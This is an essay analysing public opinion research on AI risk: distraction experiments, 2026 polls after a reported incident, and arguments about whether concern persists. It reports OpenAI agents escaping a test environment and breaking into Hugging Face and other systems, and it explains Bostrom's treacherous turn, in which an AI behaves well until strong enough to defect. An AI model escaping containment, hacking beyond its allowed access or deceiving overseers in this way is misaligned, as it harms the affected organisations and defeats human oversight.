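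For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how big their impact would be.

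The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so many that a few would seem to succeed by chance. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
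| AI's capability of causing existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the seven figures for present harms fits the idea that talk of extinction distracts people from them. In May, people who had read about extinction expected present harms to have less impact, and the result only just missed significance after the adjustment. In June, Hoes and Gilardi had more participants and asked each to rate all the statements about each type of outcome instead of just one. The effect didn't reappear, so it was probably due to chance. In February, contrary to the idea of distraction, the extinction headlines made people think AI more capable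 of causing present harms.

Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought the present harms more likely, regardless of what they had read. In University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The word "automatically" is apt because participants could rate both dangers highly, while the critics were worried about limited resources such as newspaper space, committee time and foundation budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage.

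Extinction became a popular subject in the spring of 2023, but President Biden's executive order on AI, announced at the end of October, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and the loss of jobs. Members of Congress from both parties introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. The Bletchley Park summit in November is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, though the British government explained that other international bodies were already dealing with present harms.

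Funding for work on present harms didn't stop either. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a three-year grant of $1.33 million, compared with a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for efforts focused on present harms.

Public attention didn't clearly shift away from the critics. Several gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring than before it. In Google searches from January 2022 onwards, greater interest in existential risk was associated with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, after controlling for general interest in AI. Interest in most other critics and subjects had no clear relationship with interest in existential risk.

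This evidence makes a large, immediate distraction unlikely. But nobody knows how much the foundations would have given, or what Congress would have discussed, without the warnings. Grants can take months to arrange, so those of August 2023 may reflect what a foundation thought the previous winter. Hoes and Gilardi used a control group to study individuals, but the 2023 record of what institutions did has no such comparison. Neither source can rule out a slow effect, in which young researchers, reporters and officials gradually choose to specialise in extinction instead of discrimination. Looking for that effect would mean following their careers for a decade or so.

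### What has changed since the experiments

Menon and Zhang questioned people in 2024, as did Hoes and Gilardi, while Trippenbach and colleagues did so in October 2025. Since then, American workers' fear of becoming obsolete has grown, but the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI has hardly changed. The starting levels of concern in these studies are therefore probably more out of date for jobs than for AI in general.

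It is harder to say whether a text would still have the same effect. Someone who already expects to lose her job has little room to become more worried after reading the same prediction in a survey. A forecast of rapid progress may seem more believable now that AI systems can complete some tasks that take a skilled person days. But teachers and nurses were still at work when 2026 arrived, which may make people less inclined to trust the next forecast with a date two years away. Menon and Zhang could settle some of this by repeating their experiment with the years 2028, 2032 and 2062, and asking people whether they believed what they had read.

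The most recent research on messages suggests that arguments about catastrophe work better with an example. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that July and August, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to a script about AI. In the first round, the script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies as evidence that catastrophic risks were serious. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second round replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped from its closed test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified.

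Engagious credits the story with "a sizable persuasive effect". But its researchers also changed other parts of the script. For example, they admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Focus groups are small, and these had no control group, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In the first round, participants had supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. That agrees with Menon and Zhang's finding that people can become more worried about AI without wanting different policies.

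The headlines and forecasts of 2024 came before any incident like the Hugging Face attack. Hoes and Gilardi's design would be well suited to testing how much difference such an incident makes. One group could read the old headlines about extinction, another the same headlines with an account of the attack, and a third the account alone.

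## What incidents and insiders' warnings do to public concern

Between July and October 2026, Americans learned that AI systems had broken into other companies' computers, and then heard people who build such systems warn that AI could wipe out humanity. In experiments, forecasts and short arguments had done little to change people's minds. A real incident or an insider's warning might do more. Polls from those months give some idea of whether they did.

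### From a break-in to calls for a slower pace

OpenAI acknowledged in July that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. Neither company knew about it at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, mentions other cases in which agents from major technology firms breached the websites of private companies, research institutions and several government agencies.

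Early in September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%. Blaze Media reports that these warnings prompted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to write an essay in favour of slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed with him.

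President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and he called warnings about AI a "hoax". Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns and postponed its plan to sell shares to the public. Six AI developers then signed a voluntary safety agreement with the White House, which stated no consequences for breaking it. Congress had gone into recess until after the midterm elections without agreeing on a law.

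### Questions asked before and after

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos have asked Americans since March 2026 what impact AI is having on society. The share who called it negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September. That poll of 1,277 adults had a margin of error of three points. If the August poll had the same margin, the change between them has a larger one, √(3² + 3²) or about four points, because both polls contain error. The true change could be anything from a fall of one point to a rise of seven.

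The 39% was also the highest figure since March, but that adds little evidence that opinion changed. If Ipsos had asked every month and opinion had stayed the same, September's reading would still have been the highest of the seven about one time in seven by chance.

OpenAI had already acknowledged the break-in by August, so this comparison mainly measures the effect of the resignation and the calls for a slowdown. These warnings swayed few people, if any. Many could still have been swayed, since only 11% called AI's impact positive and half weren't sure or didn't answer.

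Another Reuters/Ipsos question comes closer to existential risk. In October, 62% of registered voters said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that the share was roughly the same in August 2025. The break-in, the resignation and the calls for a slower pace came between the two polls. Both polls had more than 4,000 respondents and a margin of error of about two points, so a change of more than about three points would probably have shown up.

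This is the best evidence that the events of 2026 did not greatly increase the number of people who think AI could end humanity. It can't show whether the people who already thought so became more worried.

| Question | Before | After | Change in points | Margin for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society (adults) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | +3 | About 4 |
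| Reuters/Ipsos: AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (voters) | About 62%, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 | About 0 | About 3 |
| Reuters/Ipsos: the government should not use AI to determine the target of a military strike (voters) | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 | +8 | About 3 |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives (adults) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | −2 | Quinnipiac calls the result "little changed" |

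Only the answer about military strikes clearly changed. The change may reflect the summer's news, since people who have read about AI agents escaping from a test have a new reason not to let AI choose targets. But the war with Iran could also have changed people's views on military AI, even without that incident. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports 48% for the 2025 answer because it counts all adults instead of voters.

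Quinnipiac's question is a weaker test of how the incidents affected public concern, because someone could be horrified by the attack on Hugging Face and still expect AI to be useful in her own daily life.

### Comparisons that mislead

Some apparent changes come from comparing different questions. In August 2025, 71% of adults told Reuters/Ipsos they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In October 2026, 84% of voters called AI a threat to American workers. These figures don't establish a 13-point rise in concern, because a threat to workers is much milder than permanent unemployment, and the second poll covered voters rather than all adults.

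The figure for the pace of AI has the same problem. In an AP-NORC poll on 24–28 September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC gave no earlier figure of its own for comparison, but two other pollsters had asked similar questions before the break-in.

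*Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports that 59% of respondents to a Fox News survey in January said AI was moving too quickly. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought so. The 64% is five points above Fox's figure and seven below YouGov's, but neither difference justifies reporting that alarm had grown or fallen. The earlier polls do show that most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before they heard about Hugging Face.

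YouGov found more signs of rising concern than Reuters/Ipsos did. It titled its report on a poll from 18–21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Its British branch published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of warnings that month. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points, while the share of conservatives fell by one point. Unless people in the middle became much less worried, the share among all Americans must have grown.

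Some of that growth probably came after June 2025, when YouGov's figure for all Americans was slightly lower than in 2023. But much besides the incidents happened over that period of more than a year. The two pollsters' results may also be compatible, because Reuters/Ipsos asked whether AI could put humankind's future at risk and YouGov asked how concerned people were. News can make people more worried about a danger they already thought possible.

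### Opinion soured before the break-in

Views of AI had become more negative in the year before the incidents. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64% over the same period. The share who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%.

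In a separate series of surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of people who believed AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Semafor had reported these results by the end of July, so the break-in probably had little effect on them.

In Quinnipiac's series, the large rise in pessimism came before the incidents, and the figure then stayed about the same. The September polls alone don't show this timing, so a reader could easily credit the incidents with all the pessimism.

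The most useful baseline is *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The centre surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Of these, 1,241 people took part both times. The second survey ended just before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible for the attack.

In the first survey, 41.9% of respondents expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, compared with 39.5% in the second. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −7.2 to +2.4 points, so there is no good evidence of any change. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI didn't rise either, going from 78% to 76%.

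Opposition to new local data centres, by contrast, rose from 48.9% to 60.6%. The confidence interval for the increase was 6.9 to 16.6 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Public opinion about AI can evidently shift by about 12 points in four months without an incident involving a runaway agent, at least on the question of local data centres.

Individual answers were much less stable than the totals. The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Many people therefore became more or less worried during a spring without a famous incident, and those changes mostly cancelled out. Someone who was calm in June and alarmed in September may sincerely blame the news, but some people would have changed in the same way without it.

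### Why an incident might frighten people

An incident makes a risk easier to picture. After the incident in July, people who worried about AI escaping human control no longer had to imagine how it might happen, because they could point to a company that had lost track of its own agents.

The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October fits this explanation. The Pulse of NH reports that 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for eliminating many jobs and 33% for causing human extinction. Nobody can tell how much the summer's incidents contributed without an earlier reading, and most people already knew about hacking from stolen passwords and leaked bank details.

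The figures also suggest that this effect may stop short of fear of human extinction. An attack on a company's computers shows that AI agents can attack computers. To fear that AI will end humanity, people must also believe that agents will become far more capable, that humans won't be able to stop them, and that the agents would do something that kills everyone. Someone can take the attack very seriously and still reject one of those beliefs.

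Many people, like most participants in Engagious's focus groups, may not have heard about the attack. The September calls for a slowdown probably reached more, since 69% of respondents told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed that news. Some of them may have said so after seeing only a headline, because people like to appear well informed in surveys.

### Why an insider's warning might be credible

When the head of an AI company warns that AI could be dangerous, he risks losing customers and investors, and he invites stricter laws. A listener may reason that he would not take those risks unless he believed the warning.

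A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a company head privately believes AI is dangerous. She expects a head who believes it to say so publicly 80% of the time. If a warning would hurt his business, she expects a head who doesn't believe it to give one only 10% of the time. The chance of a sincere warning is then 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the chance of an insincere one is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. When she hears the warning, she should raise her estimate that he believes it from 30% to 77% (0.24 ÷ 0.31).

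Now suppose the warning also makes his product sound powerful, so that a company head who doesn't believe it would give it 60% of the time. The chance that he gives the warning without believing it is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and she should raise her estimate only to 36% (0.24 ÷ 0.66). She learns much less from the same words when he has something to gain. Even in the first case, the warning is evidence only of what he believes, and he could be wrong.

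The people and companies that gave warnings in September made different sacrifices. The researcher who resigned gave up his job, though a dramatic resignation can also bring attention. A company that publishes an essay in favour of a slower pace gives up little until it actually slows down, and a slowdown that applied to everyone might even protect the companies in the lead. OpenAI gave up more by cancelling a release than it would have by publishing an essay, so the cancellation is better evidence that the company was worried, though it may have been worried about lawsuits as well as harm to humanity.

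### Warnings as self-promotion

Critics had doubted the industry's motives for years. In Vox's 2023 article *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said that OpenAI's carefully phrased calls for regulation covered only AI above a certain threshold, which left out everything the company already sold. OpenAI had also lobbied the European Union for weaker rules. In the critics' view, warning about a future superintelligence makes a company look responsible and its products look powerful.

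Many Americans are suspicious enough of AI companies to find this plausible. In September 2026, 74% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. When CBS News asked in May why companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities thought one of the main reasons was to give the companies more power.

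This distrust came before the summer's events. In a 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 82% of voters didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves. In the 2026 Gallup and Bentley survey, only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from earlier years.

People who distrust a company may still believe its warnings. A smoker who distrusts a tobacco company, for example, may believe it when it admits that cigarettes cause cancer. Distrust can even make the danger seem greater, because someone who thinks AI could escape control will worry more if she thinks the people in charge of it are reckless. The polls measure trust in AI companies and their leaders in general, so they can't show whether people found the September warnings sincere.

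In Engagious's focus groups, warnings from the heads of AI companies convinced liberals more than conservatives, which gives some support to the self-promotion reading. A pollster could test whether the messenger matters by showing everyone the same warning and randomly attributing it to a chief executive, a researcher who had resigned or a university professor.

### When politicians repeat the warning

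Most people never read an essay by the head of an AI company, but they may hear a politician repeat its argument. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a right-wing ally of Trump, were among those who called for federal action in 2026. A voter who hears the same warning from both sides can't easily dismiss it as partisan.

But Republicans also heard their own president call the warnings a hoax. If voters follow their party's leaders, the September news should have alarmed Democrats more than Republicans, and the polls show such a gap. In the AP-NORC survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

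But the parties had already begun to diverge before the break-in. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports on surveys that ended in June. The table shows the share of each party's supporters who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% |
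| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

Republicans were the more worried party until 2024. Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties have hardly changed. Trump's return to office in January 2025 may explain part of this, because his support for fast AI development gave Republicans a reason to like it and Democrats a reason to dislike it. The same reaction would explain why liberals, but not conservatives, became more worried about extinction.

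CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that views of AI did not closely follow partisanship. It also found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats supported stricter government regulation, and a third of Republicans thought the Trump administration wasn't taking the risks seriously enough.

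Neither party has gained much from this. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither.

### Why polls can't separate the events

Suppose concern had risen by ten points between June and October. The break-in, the resignation, Amodei's essay, the politicians' reactions and the election campaign could all have contributed. Two polls measure only the total change, so they can't show how much of it each event caused. Larger samples would make the estimate of the total more precise but wouldn't separate the causes.

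More frequent polls would help only a little, because the September events came so close together. Public First began polling for Politico on 13 September, when the staff warnings and Amodei's essay were already in the news. A daily poll might have caught a jump after the resignation, but the essay followed before anyone could have seen whether it would last.

Some of the events also led to others. The staff warnings prompted Amodei's essay, which led Altman and Musk to say that they agreed. If the resignation frightened few people directly but set off everything that followed, it is unclear whether the fear caused by the essay should count as an effect of the resignation.

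Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't wouldn't solve this, because those who follow AI news probably cared more about AI to begin with. A panel such as Annenberg's could reduce the problem, because the researchers know what each person thought before the break-in. They could ask the same people again, find out which events each had heard about, and compare how much their answers had changed. This would still fall short of an experiment, because two people with the same opinion in June could differ in ways that affect both what they read and how they react to it.

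### Slow down, but don't stop

Most Americans who worry about AI don't want to abolish it. In the September CBS News poll, very few respondents wanted AI development to stop completely, and more wanted to slow it down. Most thought the United States needed AI to be competitive and had to develop it faster than China. They also thought it could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. They wanted companies and the government to share responsibility for managing AI, and more people thought the government should restrict its development than promote it.

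Support for slowing AI was already high before the incidents.

| Poll | What people supported |
|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, 2023, in Vox | 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development, 8% to speed it up |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds an immediate pause until safety is proven |
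| Fox News, December 2025 | 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach, 2 in 10 rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026, in Blaze Media | 48% of adults wanted a pause, 31% wanted development to continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September 2026, in The Straits Times | 55% of adults called slowing down a good thing, 13% a bad thing |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026 | 30% of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until their safety can be evaluated, 47% wanted them to slow down |

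The lower figures from September 2026 don't mean that support had fallen, since each pollster offered different answers. Politico let people choose between a pause and continuing, so someone who wanted to continue more slowly had no obvious answer. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, used the wording "until safety is proven", which makes a pause sound like common sense.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% chose a temporary halt that applied only to powerful AI systems. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. A person could want the temporary halt and still look forward to the medical discoveries.

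Competition with China divides people more when a pollster makes them choose between safety and staying ahead. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. The CBS respondents who wanted both a slower pace and a lead over China didn't have to choose. They could have both if China also slows down, or if the United States is far enough ahead to slow down and keep its lead.

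People disagree much more about who should oversee AI. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to do it, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry came first even though most Americans distrust it, perhaps because many also distrust politicians.

Support for a pause is similar in the United States and five other countries. Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each country the same question on the same days in September, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian-language news site. In Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States, 45% to 51% wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI, while 31% to 40% wanted it to continue. Party differences were larger in the United States than elsewhere. Among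 people who had voted for Trump in 2024, 44% supported a pause and 40% opposed one, and almost half thought the country should not fall behind in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

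## Whether the threat will stay on people's minds for years

In May 2014, Brian Tomasik, who writes about ethics and the long-term future, found it hard to imagine that society would ignore advanced AI forever. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, he predicted that awareness would either build gradually or arrive with an "AI Sputnik moment", an event as startling as the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. He thought people ignored the subject because they had other worries, AI seemed far off, and they had seen it in so many films that they dismissed it as science fiction.

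Tomasik thought early work on AI policy by a few people was probably worthwhile, but not vastly more valuable than other projects, partly because society would "pick up the slack" once the topic became more prominent. In February 2015, after the wave of attention that followed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he added a note that the publicity had come "far sooner than I imagined it would".

So Tomasik was right that the subject would become prominent but wrong about when. But a prominent subject can lose attention. News coverage of AI seems to have fallen after 2018, a few years after his note, and it took the release of ChatGPT to bring it back.

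### The case for lasting awareness

Tomasik didn't claim that awareness would last once it came, but his view of how AI will develop suggests an argument that it would. He expected a soft takeoff, a gradual transition to AI beyond human level that changes the whole of society over years. The alternative is a hard takeoff, in which a single computer or group of computers rapidly becomes superintelligent on its own. The argument for lasting awareness has four premises:

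1. In a soft takeoff, machines replace people only partly at first, and the process takes years.
2. Each new ability reminds people that machines might replace them.
3. No event settles the question by showing that replacement definitely will or won't happen.
4. People come across AI every day, so they don't need the news to remind them of it.

If all four are true, people will probably keep thinking about replacement for years. In the simple model of attention described earlier, new AI abilities would renew attention, and daily contact with AI would slow the decline between them.

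Tomasik expected a soft takeoff for several reasons. Almost all advances in AI had come in small steps, and even a perfect method would need a lot of computing power, which usually grows steadily. He also found it fairly convincing when the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued that an AI trying to become a world power by improving itself would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people. Hall thought it would do better to specialise and sell its services, as most people do. Developments since 2023 fit Tomasik's first reason so far. AI has improved quickly but without one enormous leap, and it has taken over some tasks in some jobs while most people have kept working.

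The third premise also seems sound. Someone who fears a hurricane can relax when the season ends, but a bookkeeper who still has her job in 2028 won't know whether she will have it in 2032. The question of extinction also stays open for as long as people are alive, because surviving so far doesn't rule out extinction later.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because people can use something every day without thinking about its dangers. Cars kill about 40,000 Americans a year, but most drivers don't worry about being killed when they drive. In the 2023 British experiment, people who used ChatGPT became less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity. Using a chatbot reminds people of AI, but it may not remind them of being replaced unless the chatbot does work they are paid to do.

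The argument therefore applies better to the fear of losing work than to the fear of extinction. A translator may think about being replaced whenever her agency sends her fewer manuals, but using a chatbot to plan a holiday gives her little reason to think about human extinction. Workers' fear of becoming obsolete did rise between 2025 and 2026, while concern about AI in general stayed level.

### Smoke under the door

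Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees with the third premise but draws a gloomier conclusion. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), he argues that people will never agree that it is time to act, because no advance will settle the question.

His main example is a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted. When students were in groups of three, only three of the eight groups reacted, even though the smoke became thick enough to make people cough.

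A student alone reacted 75% of the time, so if three students had decided independently, at least one should have reacted in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reacted in only three of the eight groups. Eight groups is a small sample, but the result is so far below 98% that the students must have influenced one another. A student who sat with two actors pretending not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and the others look calm for the same reason.

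Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm mainly makes it socially acceptable to leave. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He thinks AI progress will always be more like smoke, because people can explain away any advance, as they did with chess.

Even the people developing a technology can misjudge how soon it will arrive. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, only two of them suggested anything.

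Yudkowsky's argument depends on the premise that people judge danger by how calm others look. This explains why people don't act, but not whether they pay attention. The students in the smoky room noticed the smoke and came up with explanations for it, such as steam from the air conditioning. He could therefore be right even if everyone thinks about AI every day.

Since 2023, people have continued to disagree about what AI's progress means, as he predicted. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists tasks that people once proposed as signs that AI with general human abilities was near, including playing Go, creating art and driving cars. AI systems can now do these tasks, but there is still no wide agreement that such AI is close.

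But the embarrassment has faded more than one would expect from Yudkowsky's essay. Heads of AI companies have warned of extinction, and most Americans think slowing down would be good. Someone who raises these concerns at a dinner party today is unlikely to look foolish. Still, Trump dismissed the warnings, so there was no shared understanding that it was time to act.

Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant very late, when even sceptics might say that human-level AI was ten or fifteen years away. This makes his prediction hard to test, since open alarm could mean either that he was wrong or that there isn't much time left. *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* suggests a clearer standard, by which an event would count as an alarm if it made 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, a writer on AI, did at the time. The essay gives a 25% chance of getting neither an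 alarm nor an interesting explanation for its absence, though its author admits the probabilities are guesses.

### How worry can spread without an alarm

Katja Grace (2021), the lead researcher at AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in the essay *Beyond fire alarms*. She thinks he misunderstands how people escape from danger, including fires. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. Grace thinks real alarms help mostly by waking people up, and sometimes because somebody in authority makes everyone leave.

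She argues that worry usually grows through conversation. For example, one person casually asks whether anyone can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Each remark makes the next one less embarrassing, so the group can become alarmed without a decisive event.

She gives two examples from science. In the 1970s, a few biologists became worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Their concern led to the Asilomar conference on the risks, although other scientists opposed them until the end. In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were damaging the ozone layer, and several countries banned them. Smaller groups had been worried and investigating before the report.

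Grace's argument depends on worry passing from one person to the next, which doesn't always happen. She describes hearing an extremely loud bang while standing with colleagues in a foreign city. They joked about it and changed the subject, but she stayed worried and secretly looked it up on her phone. If one of the others had sounded worried, the conversation might have turned serious.

A small change in one person's caution can change what a whole group does. Suppose five people are in a smoky room. The first will leave whatever the others do, the second will leave once one person has left, the third once two have, and so on. All five leave. But if the second person is slightly more worried about looking silly and waits until two others have left, only the first person leaves.

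If public concern works like this, polls could stay level for years and then change quickly after a small event. Three years of steady answers to Pew's question would then be weak evidence about the next three. It would also be hard to predict which event would cause the change, because nobody knows how many people would speak up if one more person did.

Grace also noticed that people are often proud of their fears. Once a fear belongs to one political side, its members get approval for expressing it and don't care if the other side laughs. She thought this had happened with climate change. The same thing may have begun with AI, as concern has risen among liberal Democrats and fallen among conservative Republicans since 2023. Party loyalty could sustain the fear among Democrats during a quiet year, but it would also give many Republicans a reason to dismiss it.

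### When better machines look safer

The second premise would fail if new abilities reassured people. Bostrom imagines this happening in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from *Superintelligence*. In his story, a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgment, so engineers build smarter systems, which cause fewer accidents. After years of this, people conclude that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is."

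Bostrom describes a future in which earlier warnings about AI have come to nothing, and anyone who still expects a catastrophe has to explain why. Large industries depend on AI, and researchers are excited about a new, more general system that has behaved perfectly in every test. When they release it, it destroys them. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way.

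People in the story are being reasonable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is dangerous. She expects dangerous AI to have a 50% chance of causing a visible disaster each year, and safe AI never to cause one. After one quiet year, she should lower her estimate to 11% (0.1 ÷ 0.9). After five, it should be below 1%. But if a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, she would see the same quiet years whether or not AI was dangerous, so her estimate should stay at 20%.

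Bostrom's argument depends on visible harm becoming rarer as AI improves, which doesn't fit recent events well. OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face in 2026 because they were so capable, and the chatbots of 2023 could not have done it. Americans' overall concern about AI has also not fallen since 2023, although it should have if better systems were reassuring them.

Failed forecasts about jobs have already given people a reason to doubt the next one. If AI companies improved their safeguards after the Hugging Face attack and nothing similar happened for five years, many people would probably conclude that the problem was solved. They might be right, but the public couldn't easily tell whether the problem was solved or an AI was waiting to act.

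### When progress stops being remarkable

People may also stop talking about something without feeling any better about it. This can happen through normalisation, when something unusual comes to seem ordinary. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied this using tweets about the weather in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*.

The researchers collected 2.18 billion tweets sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and picked out those that mentioned weather. For each county and week, they compared the temperature with that week's average for 1981–1990. They also accounted for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users. Because temperatures had changed more in some places and seasons than in others since the 1980s, they could see whether people who had already lived through unusual temperatures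 still commented on them.

People tweeted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season, but this effect faded when the same weather came back year after year. In cold weather, unusually low temperatures stopped being remarkable after about five years in a row. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, especially the more recent of those years. Hot, humid weather seemed to become unremarkable even faster, though the evidence was less precise.

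Moore and colleagues tested whether people had adapted by measuring the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these tweets more negative, and still did so after five to ten years, even though people had stopped remarking on the weather.

Anyone who judges the present against the recent past will find steady change hard to see. Suppose a town warms by 0.05 °C a year, and its residents compare each summer with the one four years earlier. Every summer will seem only 0.2 °C warmer than normal, even after 60 years, when the town is 3 °C warmer. In projections for this century with very high emissions, the study's own estimates imply that an average of 26% of years would be cooler than people expect.

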